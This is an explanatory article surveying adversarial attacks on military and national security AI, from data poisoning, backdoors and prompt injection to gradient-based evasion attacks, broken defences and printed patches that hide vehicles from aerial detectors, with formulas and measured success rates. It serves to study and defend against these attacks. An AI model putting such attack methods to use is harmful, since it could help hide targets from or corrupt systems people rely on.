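# Adversarial attacks on national security AI and how defences are kept current

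## National security AI and the ways it can be attacked

National security AI is AI used by armed forces, intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, including commercial models. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system err, leak information, stop working or serve the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first known examples to 1988 and the first against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute inputs that fool neural networks, the type of model used in nearly all military AI today.

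### The systems in use

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is the clearest current example of image recognition in war. It grew out of a 2017 project to label drone footage automatically. The platform now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images detect objects and draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces or no-strike zones. Another component proposes which weapon to assign. Palantir says people still select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

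*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users had doubled since January, and quoted an official who credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This reduction matters to an attacker because far fewer people are left to notice when the system draws a box around the wrong object or misses one it should have marked.

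Maven is a decision-support system, which IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* defines as a tool that processes large volumes of data into recommendations for military decision-makers. The United States uses these systems, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* names Russia, China and Israel as other adopters.

In autonomous vehicles, a model's output steers the machine as well as informing a person. The US defence budget for fiscal 2026 included $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and $1.7 billion for maritime autonomous systems, according to Tom's Hardware. A vehicle often has to run its model on a small on-board computer, so engineers compress the model by storing its numbers at lower precision. Vassilev and colleagues warn that compression amplifies errors and can make the compressed model easier to attack than the original.

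General language models reach military staff through GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini and added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The ChatGPT version is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials' usage counts differ, but both show that more than half the department has used the portal. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) gave a total of 1.7 million users out of some 3 million personnel. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week.

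*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that staff have also built more than 100,000 custom agents on the portal. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, often with access to files and other software. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a Pentagon team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The categories also overlap. In March 2026 Maven was using a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, so a weakness in a chatbot may also be a weakness in a targeting system.

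### Training and inference

All of these systems rely on models that learn from examples. A model is a long calculation that turns an input, such as an aerial photograph, into an output, such as the label "tank". The calculation contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A small image classifier has millions of them, and a large language model has many billions. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole data set. Developers then fix the parameters and run the model on new inputs, a stage called inference.

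Language models go through several rounds of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing, much of it scraped from the web. Later rounds use smaller sets of human-written answers and human ratings to make the model helpful and to make it refuse certain requests. These refusals are learned tendencies, like the rest of the model's behaviour, and no separate rule enforces them.

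An AI model can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is its parameters. Training picks the θ that makes the average error small over many pairs (x, y) of inputs and correct answers. Data poisoning corrupts these pairs, so that training settles on a different θ. An evasion attack changes x and leaves θ alone. In model extraction, the attacker sends in many inputs, records each output f(x; θ), and trains a copy on the recorded pairs, altering neither x nor θ.

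### Where each attack strikes

An attacker can poison a model's training data long before the effects show. The attacker needs to control only part of the data, and web-scale data sets offer many ways in because no single organisation controls all the sites they draw on. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives a military example, in which a surveillance classifier trained on contaminated terrain data could misread the tactical features of a battlefield. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, points out that the people affected may never see the manipulated material, since it reaches them only through a system that has already absorbed it. INSS also counts tampering with the document stores that a model consults while running as a form of poisoning. This is easier to undo, because it doesn't change the model's parameters and its effect ends when the false document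 is deleted.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker causes a model to learn to give a particular wrong output when its input contains a trigger, such as a mark on a vehicle or a phrase in a text. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker must act once during training to plant the association and again during use to present the trigger. A supplier who hands over a finished model can plant the backdoor directly, without tampering with anyone else's data.

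An evasion attack does not require access to the model's training. In a hypothetical example in The Cipher Brief, a former leader of the CIA's digital work describes an adversary that finds a pattern it can put on its vehicles to make a reconnaissance drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. The example illustrates how little an attacker needs, since the adversary only changes how its vehicles look and does not break into a computer.

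Prompt injection also targets models while they are in use, and it exploits a weakness peculiar to language models. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. If an officer asks an assistant to summarise a report that contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may treat that sentence as an instruction. The damage is limited to a misleading summary if the assistant is a plain chatbot, but an agent that can send messages or change files can be made to take an action. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system to do this.

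In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A defence ministry faces this threat from insiders and also from hostile states, which can jailbreak the same companies' public models for help with their own operations.

Attackers extract a model by querying it to build a copy, and they seldom stop there. Someone with a good copy can study it at leisure and prepare evasion attacks or jailbreaks against the original.

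### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

Computer security has long classified attacks by the property they violate, and the same classification applies to AI. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs, usually ones that suit the attacker. An attack on availability denies users timely service. Some availability attacks use inputs that take unusual amounts of computation to process, so the attacker only needs to be able to submit inputs. For a targeting cell that has come to depend on Maven's pace, a slow system could be nearly as bad as a wrong one. An attack on confidentiality extracts information that should be protected: the model's parameters, its training data, or documents it has access to.

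Confidentiality is harder to protect in a national security AI system than in a filing system. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, a manager at Broadcom, in which an organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply-chain records, readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. An attacker who can question such a system may not need to steal any files.

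The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the parameters and can adapt the calculations used in training to find which small change to the input, rather than to the parameters, moves the output most. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs and has to search by trial, but the search can be short. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks on image classifiers typically take under 1,000 queries. They also describe gray-box cases, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

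A commercial model that a company hosts on its own servers gives outsiders black-box access. Anyone with an account can query it, within the company's limits. If a military edition shares most of its parameters with the public one, an adversary can practise attacks on the public one.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and so have white-box access to it. Its safeguards are also easier to remove, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Open-weight models also help attackers target other systems, because attacks computed on one model often work on another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an attacker can usually get a fairly close stand-in for a closed model for free.

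An adversary can influence a classified system without being able to query its network or knowing its parameters. A classified target recogniser, for example, still processes images of the adversary's tanks, and the adversary decides how they are painted. The system may also take in commercial and open-source data alongside secret data because, as Homeland Security Newswire explains, these systems generally work better with more data. The model itself may not be secret in origin, in which case secrecy protects the system's questions and answers better than it protects the model. At the conference Harper covered, a Pentagon official said that frontier models, meaning the most capable commercial ones, would go onto the secret and top-secret networks too. The Pentagon also cannot use commercial data centres to train on classified data, and secure computing is scarce, so much of the training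 will probably continue to happen outside secure facilities.

### Why this differs from a software bug

An engineer can fix an ordinary software flaw by finding the faulty lines of code, correcting them, shipping the patch and checking that the old attack no longer works. Adversarial attacks mostly exploit learned flaws, which are spread across a model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues observe that users may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source code.

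Vulnerable models are hard to repair. Developers can train a model on examples of an attack labelled with the correct answers. This makes the model more robust but usually less accurate on normal inputs, and it covers only the attacks they thought of. Fully removing the influence of poisoned data requires retraining without it, from the start or from a saved earlier version, and some backdoors have survived later safety training. Cryptographers can prove certain schemes secure under stated conditions, but the machine learning algorithms in common use have no such proofs. According to one theoretical result, if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that brings it out.

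Flaws can also spread through shared models and data. Many applications are built on a few large models, so a flaw in one model can appear in everything built on it. GenAI.mil has at least tens of thousands of agents, built on no more than five model families. Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* argues that poisoned data rarely stays inside one military system, because civilian and military users mix and reuse the same data sets.

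Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability and mainly leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. This is partly right. Camouflage and decoys fooled human spotters long before cameras had software, and Vassilev and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. But the fix for SQL injection doesn't work inside a language model. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, whereas a language model takes in both as one stream.

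### Are attacks outrunning defences?

If flaws of this kind cannot be patched permanently, defenders have to keep up with new attacks. The questions for the history from 2013 onwards are therefore whether attacks have improved faster than defences, and how a defender could tell. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief thinks the attackers are ahead. That informed opinion carries some weight, but no measurement supports it, and measurement is a large part of the difficulty.

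According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the success rate of prompt injection attacks has fallen over time, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of only about 7 percent per attempt would produce that result, and at least one of fifty attempts would succeed 97 percent of the time. How strong a defence appears therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows. It also depends on whether the tester knew the defence and designed the attack to beat it. Studies differ on such points, and Vassilev and colleagues complain that results for evasion and poisoning are routinely incomparable because reliable benchmarks are lacking.

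Outside the laboratory, a defender may not know that an attack took place. According to one result, detecting an altered input is as hard as classifying it correctly, so an alarm tends to fail where the model fails. Mistakes also happen without an enemy's involvement. Homeland Security Newswire reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship because an AI system, using signals intelligence and open-source data, had led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this as a hazard of combining data sources and does not allege an attack. If someone had planted the misleading data deliberately, the analysts could have seen exactly the same output.

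## 2013 to 2020: Altered inputs fool classifiers and most defences fail

Two groups worked out how to fool neural networks in 2013, starting from different problems. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented that year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) asked whether a criminal could slip a malicious PDF past a learned detector. Their detectors counted how often certain structural keywords appeared in a file. Parts of a PDF are easy to add but hard to delete without breaking the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. Against a simple linear detector, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker couldn't see the detector and trained a stand-in on 100 files labelled with the detector's answers.

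Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks at first seemed to hold up much better largely because the attack was getting stuck. It followed the slope of the detector's score, and the network's score was flat in many places, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pushed the file to resemble legitimate files, the attack could continue. For years afterwards, researchers kept mistaking stuck attacks for evidence that a model was secure.

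The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. They found such a change, usually too faint to see, for every network and every picture they tried. In one example, a network labelled altered photographs of different things as "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. When noise made handwritten digits barely readable, a classifier still identified 51 percent of them correctly, while targeted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced the classifiers' accuracy to zero.

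### The attacker's problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in the form that most later work uses. A loss function L measures how wrong a model's output is. With the parameters θ fixed, the attacker raises L by adding a change δ to the input x:

maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

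Here y is the correct answer, δᵢ is the change to one input value (for a photograph, one colour value of one pixel), and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. This limit is a rough substitute for requiring that a person not notice the change. A common choice for ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Some researchers instead limit the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared δᵢ), which permits large changes to a few pixels.

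Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a very cheap approximate solution. The same calculation that trains a network can also produce the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. Their fast gradient sign method ignores the steepness and moves every pixel by the full ε in its harmful direction:

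x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Small changes can do this much damage because their effects add up across thousands of inputs. For example, a linear classifier might multiply each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, add up the results to get a score s, and give the probability of "tank" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.05 and the picture scores +2, a probability of about 88 percent. The attacker moves every input by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by 0.0005 on average, so 10,000 of them lower it by 5, to −3, and the probability falls to about 5 percent. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight were exactly 0.05 in size, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much. A classifier that handles ordinary camera noise can therefore still fail under attack.

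The method is exact for a linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly around any given input. The attack works whether or not this explanation is right, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on it. The paper found that real networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

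Because a deep network does bend, the gradient at the starting picture can mislead after a large step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore repeats the method in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The step size α is smaller than ε, the attacker recalculates the gradient at each new point, and Π moves any value outside the bound back to it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a model that could withstand PGD should withstand the others too. This gave defenders a definite target, but it assumed that the gradients were informative.

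### Attacks on models the attacker cannot see

Computing the gradient ∇ₓL requires white-box access, which an enemy will rarely have to a military system. But attacks computed on one model tend to work on others, a property called transfer, so an enemy can compute the attack on a different model. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer from the start, even between networks trained on separate data. In their tests, digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled a different one between 2 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

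An attacker can raise these rates by building a better stand-in, as Biggio's group did with its 100 labelled files, or by altering the image so that the stand-in misclassifies it by a wider margin. The attacker may not need a new calculation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single faint patterns that make a network misclassify most images they are added to, and that carry over to other networks.

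Keeping a classified model's parameters secret gives some protection against transfer attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because networks that start training from different random parameters can end up quite different inside. But a success rate that a researcher would call weak may be enough for an enemy who needs one vehicle in three to go unrecognised. The defender also can't work out how good the enemy's stand-in model is.

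### Three rounds of broken defences

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to classify altered images correctly, and most had failed. Several groups turned to the apparently easier task of detecting such images and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, each against up to three attackers: one who didn't know the detector existed, one who knew its design but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their inventors believed. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

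One of the ten detectors, for example, was a network retrained with altered images as an extra category, labelled "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of new altered images that the attacker had built using the original network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network, treating "adversarial" as one more label to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger. The retrained network had learned to recognise the products of one attack on one model, and because the detector was itself a neural network, the attacker could follow its gradients. Hiding its parameters helped little. An attacker who trained a copy on different data succeeded 98 percent of the time, the same rate as with no detector.

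Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between natural and altered images of digits, but the difference turned out to lie in the blank border around each digit, where attacks tended to leave faint marks. The difference vanished in colour photographs, which have no such border.

The second round came a few months later. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the model as vulnerable as before but made its gradients useless for finding the weakness. They did this with operations that have no slope, with randomness, or with calculations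 so long that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

Thermometer encoding was the clearest case. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A digit flips only when the brightness crosses a threshold, so most slight changes leave the row as it was. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no slope to follow. The inventors knew this and designed an attack for their own defence. Combined with adversarial training (described below), the defence kept 80 percent accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding but calculated the slope as though the steps were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 30 percent, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the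 encoding.

The original results had contained a warning. Attacks transferred from another model had cut accuracy to 67 percent, a larger drop than the inventors' own white-box attack had caused. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one with none, so a result like this means the white-box attack is broken.

Researchers took the criticism seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The group then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and defeated every one. The researchers who had proposed twelve of these defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

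One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately obfuscated gradients. In each layer it keeps only the k largest signals and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the input alter which signals are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at any point is valid only very close to it. Its inventors reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over thousands of randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Their attack used this slope to reduce accuracy to 0.16 percent.

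The table shows that result with others from the same two studies. The data sets and the permitted size of change differ between rows, so the meaningful comparison is between the two figures within each row.

| Defence | Idea | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under an adaptive attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Replace brightness with a stepped code | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
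| PixelDefend | Clean the image with a generative model first | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | Make the model's view of the image unpredictable | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Make the gradients chaotic | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine many classifiers with different tasks | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
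| Ensemble diversity | Train several models to err differently | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Breaking these defences took little new technique. For the defence in the last row, the inventors had run their main attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent, and running for 250 steps cut it to 10 percent. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for a proper test already existed but that people were using them badly. They did not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences were worthless, only that nobody had yet shown they had value.

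### What partly survived

The two defences that Athalye's group could not push below their inventors' claims were both forms of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem described above, which PGD solves approximately. The outer part is ordinary training on the images PGD produces. Because training keeps changing the parameters, the program has to attack the model again at every step.

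The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow's group had earlier trained a digit classifier on images from their one-step attack, which cut its error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted change is large, networks trained on one-step attacks learn the peculiarities of those images and have no resistance to PGD.

Their best network trained against PGD for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, correctly classified 45.8 percent of images under a 20-step attack with ε at 8/255, while an undefended network gets almost none right. When the altered images were made using a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2 percent. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, which raised the error rate from about one image in 21 to one in eight. Training was also much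 slower, because making each altered image took seven extra gradient calculations.

The protection is also narrow. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited robustness when the size of the change is measured differently. *MultiRobustBench*, a later test described in the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended models. Accuracy was below random guessing when the attacker could pick the worst attack. This kind of training also leaves out printed patches, for example, which can change a small part of the scene by any amount.

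Randomised smoothing gives up some accuracy in return for a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, show it many copies of an image with random noise added, and take the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. They proved that no change shorter than

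R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where length is the total length defined earlier and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius R is about 0.64. The reasoning is that a small shift of the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so a large majority can't become a minority. In practice the system has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence and not with certainty.

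The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker searches, so a cleverer attack cannot break it as cleverer attacks broke the others. The price is steep, however. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues report these figures:

| Guaranteed radius | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
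| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of one brightness step. A standard ImageNet test lets the attacker move every value by four steps, which can add up to a length of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table. An attacker can therefore get around the guarantee with a change that is longer than the radius but still inconspicuous. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes attacks designed to get past certified defences. The theorem guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct.

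### Image robustness by 2026

Robustness has improved slowly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly and 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test. Mądry's network scored 45.8 percent on a weaker test in 2017, so the gain is at least 29 points. But the most robust model still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack, even though they are tiny and fall into only ten categories. It is also less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5 percent right.

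Results are worse on larger photographs, which are closer to what a drone or satellite records. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 73 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 47 percent under attack, with the attacker's changes limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10. On unaltered images, they are about 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports similar results for eleven robust classifiers, which score between 38.8 and 53.6 percent under AutoAttack. A military buyer would give up accuracy every day for partial protection against an attack that might come rarely, and it's not obvious that most buyers should accept that.

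Large commercial models are vulnerable too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (May 2026) ran plain PGD on publicly available image encoders, the component that turns a picture into numbers a language model can use. They then gave the altered pictures to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, without any knowledge of those models' internals. In tests that made models mistake one person for another or pass forbidden images as harmless, the attacks succeeded between 22 and 100 percent of the time across six commercial models. The technique dates from 2016. Training a model to refuse bad requests does nothing to help, because the models followed their instructions but misread the picture.

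Zhang and colleagues tested the public products. Military editions may filter images differently, but the Pentagon has used models from all four families. The results also qualify the earlier pessimism about transfer rates. Hidden instructions in images carry over poorly from one model to another. Misrecognition is the failure that matters most in target recognition, and images that one model misrecognises do carry over well, probably because different encoders learn similar low-level features.

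### Testing against the next attack

The defences in the cases above scored well against known attacks but had almost no robustness, even though their inventors weren't careless. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker has to find only one way through, whereas a defender has to show that there is none. They recommend finishing the defence first and then having someone who knows exactly how it works attack it. If the defence changes afterwards, the test no longer counts and someone has to attack the new version.

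A real enemy may well know less than this, and secrecy did help Mądry's network by 18 points. But it made no difference to the digit detector that Carlini and Wagner copied, and designs leak or can be guessed. Athalye and colleagues think a credible test should at least let the attacker know the model's design and training method and query the model. Defenders can treat any remaining secrecy as extra protection.

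It is unclear whether anyone can carry out such tests at scale. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and when its makers ran it on more than 50 defended models, most were over 10 points less robust than reported, according to *Auto-ART*. It is good for weeding out weak defences, but it always uses the same four attacks, and a defence can beat those and still be vulnerable to others. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They wrote that in 2020, before AI agents could do research. A 2025 study of twelve defences for language models found much the same pattern of failure. If Tramèr and colleagues are right, keeping a defence current depends largely on skilled labour, because somebody has to study each defended system and try to break it, and do so again whenever the system changes.

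## 2018 to 2022: Defence researchers test attacks on military image recognition

Most of the attacks in the previous section alter an image file. An army that wants to hide a vehicle from a drone usually can't reach the file, which is inside the enemy's camera or network, so it has to change the scene in front of the camera. In 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced one way to do this, called the adversarial patch. It is a conspicuous sticker with a computed pattern that changes a classifier's output in almost any scene. Over the next five years, defence researchers tested whether patches would work on the overhead images that armed forces rely on.

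### Making a pattern survive outdoors

The usual target in this research is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and scores how likely each box is to contain one. The system reports only boxes that score above a threshold. To hide a vehicle, the attacker has to keep its score below that threshold as the camera moves.

A pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail in the next, because the angle, distance and light have changed and the printer has shifted the colours. A method called expectation over transformation deals with this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views at once. Its inventors used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. For overhead images, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, set a problem of this form:

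choose P to minimise the average, over images x and simulated views t, of S(x, t(P)) + a · N(P) + b · V(P)

P is the pattern, and t(P) is the pattern after random changes in size, angle, brightness and contrast. S is the highest score the detector gives to any box in the image. N measures how far the colours are from those a printer can produce, V measures how abruptly the colour changes between neighbouring pixels, and a and b are the weights on N and V. At each step the program pastes the pattern onto the vehicles, runs the detector and uses the gradient to adjust the pattern, while the detector's parameters stay fixed.

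A pattern that has to work in every view is much weaker than one made for a single view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference in simulated drone images, using a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background. A patch fitted to one image made the model miss the vehicle well beyond the patch itself, over an area equal to 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels. For a patch designed to work on all vehicles and heights, the figure was 6.5 percent.

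### Trials on overhead imagery

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) was written mostly by researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, with a co-author from the Dutch defence ministry. They reasoned that analysts check only the possible targets that automatic detection software picks out, so they never see an aircraft the software misses. A patch that fools only the software might therefore hide a large aircraft more easily than netting could.

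They tested this on satellite and Google Earth images with YOLOv2, a fast and widely used detector. Covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to detect, so they also tested patches of random noise for comparison. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. With a patch one-tenth the width and height of the box around the aircraft, average precision was 37.8 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for noise of the same size. When the width and height were doubled, average precision fell to 5.6 percent with the patch and 52.3 percent with noise, so about half of the larger patch's effect came from covering the aircraft rather than from the patch's pattern. Patches beside the aircraft were much less effective, as was a small patch in duller colours.

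All of this happened on a computer. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but had not tried one.

Du's team, at two Australian universities, did print its patches, on sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The team fixed them to the roofs of three cars and filmed the cars from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, retrained on overhead photographs of cars, to which the team had white-box access. The cars' average detection scores fell by between 25 and 80 percent, depending on the car, the place and the light. Patterned strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than the roof patches in digital tests but worse outdoors.

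A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car. A car that scores 0.9 and loses a quarter of that still scores about 0.67, well above the team's threshold of 0.5. The attackers also had an advantage because they had optimised each patch on images of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. Comparing patched cars with bare ones also helped them, because covering the roof probably explains part of the outdoor result. In their digital tests of the car park, even random patterns cut scores by 51 percent, against 88 percent for optimised ones. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used roof patches of the same size. Their reported range of physical scores matches, to three decimal places, the range Du's team got for roof patches filmed from the tenth floor, so it is safer not to count their paper as a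 second trial.

A patch meant to hide a vehicle can also reveal it. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) made 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images from a vehicle detector, then trained a second detector to find the patches. He scored both detectors from 0 to 1, counting misses and false alarms. The vehicle detector scored 0.55 on bare vehicles and 0.38 on patched ones, but the patch detector scored 0.68. On average, the patches were easier to detect than the bare vehicles.

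However, the patch detector mostly missed two black-and-white patches, with detection scores of only 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten had trained it on ten of the patches, and he suspected that these two looked too different from those ten. Carlini and Wagner had found the same weakness in 2017 in detectors trained on adversarial examples from a single attack.

### DARPA's GARD programme

In February 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to fund better defences, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD (DARPA, 2019). Most defences at the time protected against particular attacks known in advance, and GARD was meant to develop ones that worked against broad classes of attack. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA sought work on theory, algorithms and evaluation methods. Intel and the Georgia Institute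 of Technology led one team under a four-year agreement.

The most visible results of the evaluation work were the tools that DARPA released to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Armory, a test platform, runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios and lets researchers change the scenario to see whether the result holds. Many of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that the GARD programme expanded. The toolbox covers evasion, poisoning and model extraction. The APRICOT data set helps researchers reproduce tests of physical patches on object detectors. Google Research contributed a collection of defences known to be broken, each built on a common idea, so that researchers could practise finding the faults.

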